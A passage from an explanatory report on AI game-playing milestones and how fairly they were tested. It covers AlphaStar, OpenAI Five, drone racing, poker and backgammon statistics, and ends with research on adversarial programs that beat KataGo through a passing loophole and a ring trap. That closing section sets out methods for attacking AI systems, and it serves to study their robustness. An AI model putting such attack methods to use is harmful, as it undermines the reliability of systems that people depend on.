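DeepMind had trained the new version of AlphaStar for only seven days, half as long as the versions that had beaten MaNa in December, so its loss doesn't show that AlphaStar needed to see the whole map to win. Korzekwa thinks the camera and the shorter training were the main causes. The new version seemed less willing to split its army, perhaps because it now had to remember what was happening off screen. He points out that the versions that played TLO had also trained for about a week, and they lost 94%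 of their practice games against the versions that later beat MaNa.

DeepMind's ratings cast some doubt on the second explanation. The company trained two new versions for seven days, one with the camera and one with the full view, and the camera version was almost as strong. Its rating of more than 7,000 was at least as high as those of the programs that had beaten MaNa. If the version that played live was about that good, a lack of training doesn't explain its defeat. It may instead have had a weakness that the December versions shared but MaNa had not yet found. The ratings came from games against other versions of AlphaStar, so they wouldn't reveal a weakness that none of those versions could exploit.

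DeepMind concluded from the same experiment that AlphaStar had beaten TLO and MaNa through better decisions, rather than through faster clicking and reactions or its view of the map. The experiment is some evidence about the view, but not about clicking or reactions, because DeepMind did not report slowing either version down.

### Is superhuman control a fair advantage?

Some people think the complaint about speed is misguided. Professionals train for years to become fast, and no tournament limits their speed. On this view, a machine that controls an army better than any human is better at an important part of the game.

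Older programs are good evidence that speed alone was not enough to beat a professional. According to DeepMind, many of them took thousands or even tens of thousands of actions a minute, yet none came close to professional level. AlphaStar beat MaNa with far fewer, so it must have chosen its actions much better than they did, in battle and probably in the economy too. Watson's fast buzzing would likewise have been useless without good answers.

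*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, gives the best reply. It explains that the game was designed with human limits in mind, and that removing those limits "changes the nature of the game". Blizzard balances its units so that each is strong against some and weak against others, but this balance assumes human speed and precision. Units that should lose to their natural enemy can win if a machine moves each one separately and exactly on time, and a player with that ability has less need to choose the right army.

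Roboticists had the same concern about a soccer robot that could fire the ball into the corner from a cannon. DeepMind had claimed that AlphaStar won through better decisions, but its superhuman control could also explain the wins. That control would be a fair advantage in a contest to find the strongest StarCraft II player of any kind.

### The limits of October 2019

DeepMind changed the conditions for its next test, with advice from TLO. *AlphaStar* (2019), an October post with the same short title as the January announcement, gives the new cap as 22 actions in any five seconds. Each action can combine a selection of units, an ability and a target, and the game's own counter may record it as up to three actions. Camera movements also count toward the 22, although the game's counter ignores them. The researchers mention no added reaction delay; the delays came from the network connection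 and the program's computing time.

DeepMind had lowered the five-second limit from 50 actions to 22, a reduction of more than half if it counted actions the same way both times. It is less clear whether 22 is a human level. It equals 264 actions a minute, which is within the range Korzekwa found for professionals in combat, but if every action counted as three, the game's counter would show 792. The *Nature* paper describes AlphaStar's peaks as substantially lower than those of humans, but this comparison has the same weakness as the January one, because people reach their highest peaks outside combat.

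The replays are more reassuring. Before DeepMind published the cap, Korzekwa looked at games from that summer that players believed were against AlphaStar. The highest peaks he saw were around 380 APM, and they did not occur in combat.

Those games took place on the European ladder, an online ranking system that matches players of similar strength. From July 2019, players could opt in to facing AlphaStar, but DeepMind did not tell them which games it was in. Anonymity gave the company a practical reason to keep AlphaStar's speed believable, since players would have easily recognised an opponent with impossible control. Anonymity probably also helped AlphaStar, because people who didn't know they were playing a machine had no reason to try the tricks that work on machines.

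Some players worked out afterwards that they had faced AlphaStar. The Dutch streamer Lowko beat an opponent who did strange things near the end of a lost game, such as dropping workers into his base to fight. When he watched the replay, he noticed that this player never used control groups, the keys that all strong human players assign to sets of units so they can select them quickly.

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and DeepMind ranked it above 99.8% of active players. Rock Paper Shotgun, a British games website, put it in the top 0.15% of the region's 90,000 players, or about the top 135, but said it could not beat the very best.

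| | December 2018 | Live game, January 2019 | Ladder, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | Everything outside the fog | About one screen at a time | About one screen at a time |
| Limit over five seconds | 50 actions | No change announced | 22 actions, including camera movements |
| Races and maps | Protoss against Protoss, one map | Protoss against Protoss | All three races, official ladder maps |
| Opponents | TLO and MaNa | MaNa | Ladder players who had opted in |
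| Result | 10–0 | 0–1 | Grandmaster with each race |

Under the stricter limits, AlphaStar was an excellent player but not the best, although its ten straight wins against professionals had suggested it was better than almost anyone. The slower pace and the camera may account for much of the difference, but DeepMind had also made the task harder in other ways. AlphaStar now had to play three races on many maps, using one neural network for each race instead of a new version for every game.

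### What critics could still object to

AlphaStar still couldn't misclick, and it still received descriptions of units as data, much as OpenAI's Dota 2 system did, rather than video of the screen. The survey milestone that required a program to play from video therefore remained unmet.

The assessment of fairness was not independent either. TLO said that AlphaStar had excellent control but "doesn't feel superhuman", and that playing it felt very fair. He is a good judge because he had lost to the earlier version, but he had also helped set the limits, and DeepMind lists him as a member of the AlphaStar team. DeepMind again published the replays, which are better evidence because anyone can examine them.

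The program also made mistakes that looked odd for a player of its rank. In the summer games, Korzekwa saw it block itself into its own base with buildings, crowd its army into a dangerous bottleneck, and continue with a plan that was clearly failing. Such faults are common in game-playing programs, and they resemble the one that MaNa exploited in January. DeepMind had tried to address them by adding "exploiter" programs to the league, meant only to find weaknesses in the main ones. MaNa thought the new limits made for compelling games but said that, as a professional, he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

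Slowing AlphaStar down had made such faults more visible and more damaging. A program that wins every battle through superior control can win the game with a poor plan. This is probably the best argument for limiting speed, even for someone who regards fast control as a legitimate skill.

### A drone that sees almost what the pilot sees

Giving a human and a machine the same view is much easier in drone racing. Pilots wear goggles that show video from a camera on the drone, so a program can fly from nearly the same information. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, most of them at the University of Zurich, built such a program, Swift, and described its races in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2023).

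Swift used only a camera and motion sensors on board the drone. It raced three champions, one at a time, over three laps of a course with seven gates. The human pilots had a week to practise on the course, and their drones matched Swift's in weight, shape and power.

| Opponent | Races | Swift won |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

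Swift also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human. The conditions were still unequal in some ways. Swift's motion sensors measured the drone's acceleration and rotation, which a pilot on the ground can't feel, and it responded in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot. But the pilots had smoother video, at 120 images a second to Swift's 30, and could continue after a crash if the drone still worked, which Swift had not learned to do.

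The equal drones limited Swift in much the way that an APM cap was supposed to limit AlphaStar. However fast Swift sent commands, its motors were no more powerful than the pilots'. Its quicker reactions still helped, so the races don't show that it chose better routes than the champions did. But unlike AlphaStar's ten wins, Swift's results did not depend on seeing things hidden from its opponents.

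### Grok 5 and League of Legends

The camera condition in Elon Musk's challenge to T1 was stricter than DeepMind's rules. To play League of Legends, a battle game between two teams of five, Grok 5 would have to recognise every character and number from the picture, which AlphaStar never had to do.

The AlphaStar dispute shows how much Musk's other condition, human speed, does not specify. A limit on average speed would let the model save its clicks for the decisive fights, as AlphaStar did, and a limit on peak speed would depend on whose peak the organisers chose and what that person was doing at the time. Musk did not mention accuracy or say whether one model would control all five characters, which would give it better teamwork than five people who have to talk to each other. Even with a camera, the model would see more than a player does, because a camera can take in the whole monitor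 at once, while human eyes see sharply only in a small area.

T1, who had just won their third world championship in a row, replied that they were ready. Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the game's developer, Riot Games, answered Musk with "let's discuss", according to PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports*. At a press conference in Seoul that December, T1's star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said that AI may have beaten humans at chess, but he believed his team could win. But the match still had no date by April 2026, International Business Times reported.

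The main obstacle was that Grok 5 was unfinished. When Musk issued the challenge, xAI expected to launch it in the first quarter of 2026, according to Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025). On 10 November 2026 an earlier model, Grok 4.8, was still in training. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that a rewrite of the company's software had contributed to the delay. He suggested the same day that Grok 5 might need another two or three months, and it was still unreleased on 7 December, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Neither xAI nor T1 appears to have called off the match, but by Musk's estimate Grok 5 would not be ready to play in 2026.

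## Playing a reduced version of the game: OpenAI Five

The first version of AlphaStar could play only one of StarCraft II's three races, on a single map. OpenAI removed much more from the video game Dota 2 so that its program could play it, then restored parts of the game over successive public matches. When the program beat the world champions in April 2019, the match allowed only 17 of the game's 117 characters but otherwise used nearly the full game.

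### How Dota 2 works

Dota 2, made by the American company Valve, is a battle game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's paper on the project, describes a square map with bases in two opposite corners. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base, which usually takes about 45 minutes. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and earns gold to buy items that make it stronger. A unit called a courier carries the items from the shop. As in StarCraft II, fog hides much of the map, so players place wards that reveal the surrounding area. Teams also fight over Roshan, a powerful monster that drops a valuable reward when it dies.

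Before play starts, the teams take turns choosing heroes in a phase called the draft. Some heroes work well together and some are strong against particular opponents, so a team can gain a large advantage in the draft.

### One against one: Dendi

OpenAI's first Dota 2 program played one-on-one. In August 2017, it beat the former world champion Danil "Dendi" Ishutin 2–0 at The International, the game's annual world championship. Both sides used the same hero.

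OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) states that the match followed standard tournament rules, with no simplifications for the program's benefit. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* objected that the conditions heavily favoured the bot. Both descriptions are defensible. Some tournaments include one-on-one games, but the format leaves out teamwork and, in this match, the draft. It also rewards quick reflexes, and the program reacted in 67 milliseconds.

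The program was easier to beat than you would expect from the score. Earlier that week, a professional called Pajkatt won a game by buying an item called the magic wand unusually early. The program's training had not included that purchase, so OpenAI added it. The company then let players at the event try to beat the program by any means. Over more than 1,000 games, they found three reliable ways to beat the same program that SumaiL, the top one-on-one player, had called unbeatable after losing to it 6–0. One was to lure dozens of computer-controlled soldiers into chasing the player around the map until the program's tower fell.

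### Five against five, with parts missing

In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) introduced OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that each controlled one hero. It beat amateur teams at a much reduced version of Dota 2. Both sides had to use the same five heroes, and nobody could place wards, attack Roshan or become invisible. The rules also excluded summoned units, illusions (decoy copies of a hero) and several items. Each hero had its own invulnerable courier, whereas a team normally shared one that enemies could kill. OpenAI conceded that the small set of heroes made the game "very different" from Dota 2 at the highest level.

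For a match on 5 August, the company restored wards, Roshan and invisibility but kept the five couriers. It also increased the pool to 18 heroes so that the teams could draft. The human players ranked in the top 0.05%, and four of the five had played professionally. OpenAI Five won the first two games in 22 and 25 minutes. The audience deliberately chose a bad combination of heroes for it in the third game, and the humans won.

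### The International 2018 and the missing couriers

OpenAI Five faced much better players at The International later that month. It lost to paiN Gaming, one of the world's top 18 teams, and then to a team of Chinese stars. The Register (2018), a British technology site, reported that between the two games, engineers changed the rewards that the program learned from. In the site's opinion, the program lacked the humans' long-term strategy.

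On 18 August, four days before the first game, OpenAI replaced the five couriers with one that enemies could kill. The extra couriers had kept bringing healing items, so the program's heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI acknowledged that the extra couriers had produced the program's aggressive style, and that many observers felt they were not watching real Dota. But it did not think the switch to one courier had caused the losses.

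A private match on 9 August supports OpenAI on this point, because OpenAI Five lost two of three games to the professional team Team Secret while it still had all five couriers. The opponents' strength may therefore be enough to explain the defeats at The International. But OpenAI Five could also no longer draft its own heroes there, because a third party set the line-ups for both games, so the couriers' effect is hard to isolate.

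OpenAI said the courier change removed the last major restriction from what most professionals consider "Real Dota". This is hard to reconcile with what it had written about the heroes two months earlier. Training also did not yet include two items, the Bottle and the Divine Rapier, which OpenAI added in October and November.

### OG

By spring 2019, OpenAI Five had trained with eight times as much computing power and won all ten of its private games against three more professional teams. On 13 April it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. OpenAI (2019) called this the first time an AI had beaten the world champions of an esport. The pool had shrunk from 18 heroes to 17 because Valve had changed one of them too much.

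OG was no longer clearly the best team. In a blog post written the next day, the researcher Irpan (2019) cited a ranking that placed OG 11th. Irpan did not think this mattered much, since OpenAI Five had also beaten other professionals and was still improving.

| | Dendi, August 2017 | Mostly former professionals, 5 August 2018 | The International, 22–23 August 2018 | OG, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
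| Players per side | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Heroes | The same one for both sides | Pool of 18 | Line-ups from a third party | Pool of 17 |
| Couriers per team | Not in dispute | Five that enemies could not kill | One that enemies could kill | One that enemies could kill |
| Main parts still missing | Teamwork and the draft | Most heroes, two items, illusions and summoned units | Most heroes, two items, illusions and summoned units, the draft | Most heroes, items for controlling several units |
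| Score, machine first | 2–0 | 2–1 | 0–2 | 2–0 |

### Why the number of heroes matters

In a Reddit Q&A, an OpenAI team member who posts as nadipity said the team began with the heroes they thought an AI would learn most easily, such as those with simple abilities and long-range attacks. They added others later to balance the pool.

The small hero pool also let the program calculate its draft picks. The program could estimate its chance of winning from any position, including the start of a game. Seventeen heroes can form about 4.9 million pairings of two teams, so OpenAI could compute an estimate for each one in advance. At each turn, the drafting program picked the hero that left it best placed against the opponent's strongest replies. All 117 heroes would form about 22 quadrillion pairings, far too many for this method. As Irpan points out, OpenAI would have needed a program that learned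 to draft.

The August 2018 match shows how much the draft could affect a team's chance of winning. OpenAI (2018) reports that after the first draft the program estimated its chance of winning at 95%, although human observers thought the teams were about even. After the audience's draft, the estimate was 2.9%. These estimates came from games the program played against itself, so they roughly describe games between equally strong teams. They may be less accurate for games against people, who play some heroes quite differently.

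In the first game against OG, OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick, and OG's next two picks raised it further. By these estimates, the world champions drafted badly. But OG had learned to draft from the full set of heroes, and a hero can become more valuable when its usual counters are unavailable. Professionals had little reason to practise with only 17 heroes. The program had trained almost entirely under that restriction, and by the time it met OG it had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself. At 45 minutes a game, that is roughly a hundred games for every possible pairing of five-hero teams.

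Human teams often have to work out during a game how to use or counter a hero combination they have never seen. One player on Reddit calculated that the hero pool covered only 0.0037% of possible five-hero line-ups, and compared OpenAI's decision to stop there with Deep Blue mastering one line of a chess opening and declaring victory. The comparison is too harsh, because after the draft OG and the program were playing something close to the full game. But the match did little to test whether the program could adapt to unfamiliar heroes.

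OpenAI thought it could add the remaining heroes with more training. Berner and colleagues found that a program trained with 80 heroes improved only about 20% more slowly at first than one trained with 17. However, they tested both programs with only five heroes, so the result doesn't show how well the first program had learned the other 75.

A more serious attempt, with up to 25 heroes, went less well. After several weeks the program played the new heroes better than about 95% of people, but it was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the OG match. It might have got there with more time. After the win, a member of the team wrote on Reddit that there was "not as much to be gained" from further competition. Stopping was a reasonable research decision, but it meant OpenAI never showed that its program could beat professionals at the full game.

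### Data, reflexes and "telepathy"

Critics also objected to how the program got its information and controlled the game. Like AlphaStar, OpenAI Five received data instead of a picture. It got about 16,000 values 7.5 times a second. Canaan and colleagues report that the technology site Motherboard called this "basically cheating". Tournaments had disqualified people for using mice programmed to carry out several actions at once, and Motherboard wrote that OpenAI Five played "like an entire team with programmable mice and telepathy". The site called for the program to learn from the picture on the screen.

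OpenAI replied that it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and that producing images for every training game would have multiplied the computing required. It also maintained that the program received only information available to a human player. But the program may have had other information when it won on 5 August 2018. Berner and colleagues' list of changes records that the team removed some "cheating" observations on 18 August, and elsewhere the paper uses that word for things a human could not see.

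The claim of "telepathy" was exaggerated but had some basis. OpenAI said in June 2018 that the five networks had no explicit channel for communicating. But they were copies of the same network and received almost the same data, so they could reach the same judgement at the same moment. The final design also shared part of each network's processed data with the other four. Human teammates have to talk, and Fogged, who played in the August match, said in PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* that people stop to ask whether their team is stronger, while the program "would just instantly know" and attack.

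OpenAI raised the program's average reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds before the August match, and the final version averaged 217. In laboratory tests, people take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see. OpenAI saw no sign that the slower reactions changed how the program played, and took this as evidence that the program's strength lay in teamwork.

That comparison overstates how quickly human players react in a game, as Berner and colleagues partly acknowledge. In the laboratory, a person waits for a signal they expect, whereas a player in a Dota 2 fight has to notice which of several heroes has begun a spell, decide what to do and aim. MoonMeander, another of the August players, was about to kill an enemy hero when a courier delivered a healing item, which the hero used at once. "No way a human could have done that," he told PC Gamer. The extra couriers may have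 helped as much as the fast reaction did.

Mike Cook, an AI researcher, viewed the project more favourably than Motherboard did. But in a blog post that Canaan and colleagues summarise, he pointed out that even with the 200-millisecond delay, the program interrupted spells and combined abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people. He also warned that its skill in team fights might make it look better at the whole game than it was, and that unusual situations could confuse it. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Clickuorice Allsorts* summed up his view of the bots as "good, but not that good". The program's defeats at The International soon afterwards fit his assessment. By April 2019, Irpan thought its reactions looked more like those of an extremely skilled person.

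The ban on illusions may have helped both sides. Merlini, who also played in August, thought it favoured the program, which never had to guess which heroes were real. But the players later learned that OpenAI had worried the program would control several units at once better than any person could, as AlphaStar did with its Stalkers. Berner and colleagues say illusions were excluded because controlling several units would have been technically complicated.

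### Four days against the public

OG's captain, N0tail, said after the defeat that his team would win at least one of five further games and would be winning "very very reliably" after 50. OG could not test this because OpenAI retired the program from professional matches. But from 18 to 21 April anyone could play it online. OpenAI wanted to know whether people could find reliable ways to beat it, as they had with the one-on-one program.

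OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. The wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some right after a bad draft and a few probably for technical or personal reasons. Excluding abandoned games lowers the win rate to 99.0%.

Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five at least once, and it lost 42 games in total. According to Canaan and colleagues, one team won ten games in a row, almost a quarter of the program's losses. GamesBeat reports that the players who beat it had an average rating of 6,500, which would put them in the top 1%, so it seems no trick simple enough for ordinary players spread in those four days. But the ten straight wins suggest that at least one team had learned to beat the program consistently, much as N0tail expected to do with practice. These games also used the 17-hero pool, so even this much larger trial did not test the full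 game.

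## How much a few games can establish

OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0, but a team exactly as good as its opponent will win both games of a two-game match a quarter of the time. Most other famous matches were not much longer, so chance could have greatly affected their scores.

### The range of winning rates behind a score

Suppose a program has a fixed probability of beating a particular opponent, called its true winning rate, and no game affects the next. A confidence interval is the range of true winning rates statistically compatible with an observed result. The usual 95% interval excludes a rate as too low if a program with that rate would equal or exceed the actual score less than 2.5% of the time. It excludes a rate as too high if such a program would score that low or lower less than 2.5% of the time.

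AlphaStar's 10–0 against TLO and MaNa is the easiest case. A program with a winning rate of p wins ten games in a row with probability p¹⁰, which equals 2.5% when p is about 69%. Any true rate from 69% to 100% therefore fits the result. For AlphaGo's 4–1 against Lee Sedol, the lower end comes from the equation

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025

where the left side is the probability of winning at least four games out of five. The solution is about 28%. The upper end is about 99%, since a program stronger than that would almost never lose one game in five.

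| Match | Score, machine first | True winning rates that fit | Chance of doing at least as well against an equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo and Fan Hui, formal games | 5–0 | 48–100% | 3% |
| AlphaGo and Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 28–99% | 19% |
| AlphaGo and Ke Jie | 3–0 | 29–100% | 13% |
| AlphaGo and professionals online | 60–0 | 94–100% | Practically none |
| AlphaStar, TLO and MaNa | 10–0 | 69–100% | 0.1% |
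| OpenAI Five and OG | 2–0 | 16–100% | 25% |
| OpenAI Five and the public | 7,215–42 | 99.2–99.6% | Practically none |
| Swift and three drone pilots | 15–10 | 39–79% | 21% |

By this standard, a five-game match can never show which player is stronger, because even a 5–0 score is consistent with a winning rate slightly below 50%. The shortest clean sweep that rules out equal players is 6–0. If the better player wins only 60% of the time, it takes about a hundred games to show who is stronger. Shin Jinseo's two wins in three games against KataGo are consistent with any winning rate from 9% to 99%, so the estimate of a two-stone gap relies heavily on his practice games.

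Chess needs a different calculation because of draws. In 1997 Deep Blue won two games, drew three and lost one, an average score of 58%. The standard deviation of its six results is 38 percentage points, and dividing by the square root of six gives a standard error of about 15 points. A true score slightly below 50% would be within one standard error of 58%, so the result is compatible with Schaeffer and Plaat's opinion that Kasparov played the better chess.

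These intervals are based only on the score, and other evidence is usually available. A 4–1 score leaves doubt about whether programs had overtaken professionals. AlphaGo's 60 online wins removed most of that doubt, although a later version of the program played those games, under shorter time limits.

### When one game affects the next

The calculations assume a constant winning rate and independent games. OpenAI Five's online games clearly did not meet these assumptions, since one team won ten in a row. If every team had the same 0.6% chance of winning each game, the probability of a given team winning ten straight would be less than one in 10²². Even with 3,193 teams trying, such a streak would be practically impossible. The program's 99.4% winning rate is an average over the teams that played, and this team's record fits a winning rate of 69% or more, as AlphaStar's record does.

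AlphaStar won its ten games using a different version of the program each time, so 69% is a lower limit on the versions' average win rate, not on the win rate of any single version. In chess, IBM's team could change Deep Blue between games, and Kasparov was still upset about game 2 for the rest of the match.

When the same cause affects several games, they provide less information than the same number of independent games. For example, five games against a player who is ill all week provide an amount of information closer to that of one independent game than five. The uncertainty is therefore usually larger than the intervals in the table.

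### A lucky win at backgammon

Dice and cards add a kind of luck that chess and Go lack. On 15 July 1979, in Monte Carlo, the program BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa, the new world backgammon champion, 7–1 in an exhibition match to seven points for a prize of $5,000. Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote the program, described this as the first time a machine had beaten a world champion at a recognised intellectual activity. But Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, also concluded from the games that Villa was the better player.

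The match lasted only five games, of which BKG won four and Villa one. A game of backgammon can be worth several points because players can offer to double the stakes. An opponent who declines loses the game at the current stake.

Berliner had the program choose a play for each of the 80 moves on which Villa had a choice. It chose the same move as Villa 51 times. Of its other 29 choices, Berliner judged one clearly better than Villa's and seven clearly worse, and he did not feel able to judge the remaining 21. In the match itself, the program made at least eight doubtful or bad plays, but only one came when it could do much harm. Luck at the end of game 3 saved it from the consequences of two serious mistakes. Villa made no serious errors in his moves, although the experts watching thought he should have accepted the double that ended game 2.

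The program also got somewhat better dice rolls, which a human assistant made for it. "There's no denying there is an element of luck," Berliner told a reporter (Bishop, *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ*). Villa also may not have taken his opponent seriously at first, because it played through a comical robot that rolled around and bumped into things.

Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player would win a seven-point match against a world-class player about a third of the time. A program as good as Villa would win half the time. The victory was only one and a half times as likely for a program of Villa's strength as for a good intermediate player, so it is very weak evidence for distinguishing the two. The bookmakers in Monte Carlo offered 3 to 2 on the program, which implies a chance of at most 40%. Berliner learned much more by judging the moves than anyone could from the score.

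### Claudico and the "statistical tie"

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each receive two private cards and share up to five more that the dealer turns face up in stages. At each stage they can bet any amount up to everything they have. A forced bet called the big blind starts the betting and is the unit for measuring results.

From 24 April to 8 May 2015, four leading specialists played 80,000 hands against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon, at a casino in Pittsburgh. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015), written by one of Claudico's creators, reports that the humans won by 732,713 chips. With a big blind of 100 chips, that is about 9.2 big blinds per 100 hands. The lead was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at the usual 95%.

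The university announced the result as a tie. Its press release, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), said the humans' lead was too small to be scientifically reliable. Tuomas Sandholm, who directed Claudico's development and organised the contest, called "even pulling off a statistical tie" a tremendous achievement. The Robot Report, a trade publication, reported the humans' winnings first and then Sandholm's view that it was a tie. Sandholm's colleague Ganzfried called it a "relatively decisive win for the humans".

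Ganzfried's description is better, because failing to reach 95% significance does not show that two sides are equal. The 95% range for the humans' advantage included zero, but it was centered on their actual lead, so it also extended to at least 18 big blinds per 100 hands, twice that lead. The most reasonable conclusion was that the humans were probably better.

The play in individual hands supported that conclusion. In one, Claudico put more than half its chips into the pot and then folded, although it had about a 33% chance of winning and needed only about 25% to justify continuing. It had rounded an earlier bet down to a size its strategy covered, so it played as if the pot were much smaller than it was. Doug Polk, one of its four human opponents, called Claudico good but not top-notch.

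Even 80,000 hands were too few to establish that the humans were better, because a player can win or lose up to 200 big blinds on one hand. The figures from this match and a later one imply a standard deviation of roughly 14 big blinds a hand. Dividing that by the square root of 80,000 gives a standard error of about 0.05 big blinds a hand, or five per 100 hands. The humans' lead was less than twice that.

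### How to remove some of the luck

Claudico's match already used duplicate play, one method of reducing luck. The organisers put the humans in pairs and dealt the same two hands in separate rooms, but swapped which hand went to Claudico. If one human had aces against Claudico's kings, their partner had kings against its aces.

In Ganzfried's example, the human with the aces wins $5,000, which looks like good play. In the other room, Claudico has the aces and wins $10,000. Adding the two results puts Claudico $5,000 ahead and suggests that it played the cards better. Scored this way, Polk and Jason Les together won 133,189 chips, while Dong Kim and Bjorn Li won 599,524. Les lost chips overall, but Polk, playing the opposite cards, won more than Les lost.

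Duplicate play removes only part of the luck. The same cards can lead to different betting in the two rooms, and good players also bluff at random. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that removes more of the luck by adjusting the result of each hand after play.

First, a program estimates how much a position is worth before and after each card. Suppose that its position is worth 200 chips on average before the last card, and that the card actually dealt raises this to 900. The card has brought 700 chips' worth of luck. If the program goes on to win 1,000 chips, the method subtracts the 700 and credits it with 300. The correction for a card is

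average estimated value over all possible cards − estimated value after the card dealt

These corrections average zero over many deals because good and bad cards come up with known probabilities. Poor estimates remove less luck, or may even add some, but they still don't favour either side.

The method also treats the program's own random decisions this way. If the program bluffs in a certain position 30% of the time, its designers know that probability exactly, just as they know the odds of drawing a card, so they can correct for the times it happened to bluff at a good moment. They can't do this for a human's decisions because nobody knows their probabilities.

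Finally, the method averages the result over all the hands the program might have held, giving more weight to those with which it would probably have made the same bets. This is possible because the opponent couldn't see the program's cards and so would have acted the same way whichever hand it held.

Burch and colleagues found that the full method can reduce the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. In another test, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a 68% reduction in the standard deviation, which also means that about a tenth as many hands are needed. The poker program DeepStack played 33 professionals, each with a target of only 3,000 hands, and *DeepStack* (2017) reports that the method could produce statistically significant results even in matches that short.

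### Libratus and Pluribus

Les had thought AI might need only another year to play clearly better than the professionals. In January 2017, he and Kim returned with two other specialists to play Carnegie Mellon's next program, Libratus. They played 120,000 hands over 20 days for a share of $200,000. Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and finished ahead of all four.

Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, calculate a probability of 0.0002 for such a result if the hands were independent. They acknowledge that the hands were not strictly independent and give the figure mainly to convey how much results vary. The players adapted during the match, and each night Libratus computed responses to up to three bet sizes that the humans had used often and that its strategy covered badly. The margin is large enough that the lack of independence hardly matters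 for the question of who won. It is harder to say how strong Libratus was on the first day, because the average includes all the overnight improvements.

Pluribus, which Sandholm and Noam Brown introduced in 2019, played the more common six-player game. In one experiment, it played 10,000 hands at a table with five professionals. In another, five copies of it played one professional at a time, for 10,000 hands in total. Its strategy stayed the same throughout, so its hands were closer to independent than Libratus's.

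| Program | Hands | Margin per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 80,000 | Humans by 9.2 big blinds | About 5 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 120,000 | Program by 14.7 | About 4 |
| Pluribus with five humans, 2019 | 10,000 | Program by 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Five copies of Pluribus with one human, 2019 | 10,000 | Program by 3.2 | 1.5 |

(The errors for Claudico and Libratus are estimates from the published significance levels.)

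Brown and Sandholm used the luck-reducing method in both Pluribus experiments. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports a p-value of 0.028 for the first result, from a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was profitable. A two-sided 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 9.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The first Pluribus result, like Claudico's, would therefore narrowly miss significance on a two-sided test, though nobody at Carnegie Mellon called it a tie. The second experiment is stronger evidence because its interval lies entirely above zero.

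### A weakness that ordinary play did not find

A larger sample of games gives a better estimate of how a program does against the people who play it, but doesn't show how it would do against someone who knows its worst weakness. By late 2022, people had been practising with KataGo for about three years, and it was far stronger than any professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found two ways to beat it that, as far as they knew, nobody had used before.

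Researchers trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It started from random play and practised against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary Go program uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It relied on a technicality in the rules for computer Go. KataGo would pass while a few of the adversary's stones remained in territory that a human would consider safely KataGo's. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo got no points for that territory. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

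They then trained another adversary against the corrected version. This adversary led KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it lost the whole group, often until the previous move. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting far above human strength. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

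Human amateurs can easily beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, so these players cannot be ranked on a single scale of strength.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help during play, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones. This handicap doesn't measure strength as the one in Shin's match did, because it would make Pelrine at least nine stones stronger than a program that can give the world's best player two.

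Other people used the same strategy to beat several other programs, including ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. A 20–0 score is consistent with a winning rate of 83% or higher, but that estimate applies only to opponents who play as those professionals did.

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon won almost no games against the new versions. But after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version at the same superhuman setting.

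Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- KataGo's training on examples of the trap still left a weakness. A new adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. Another won 91% against a December 2023 version, at a lower setting, by getting it to give away two stones for no reason.
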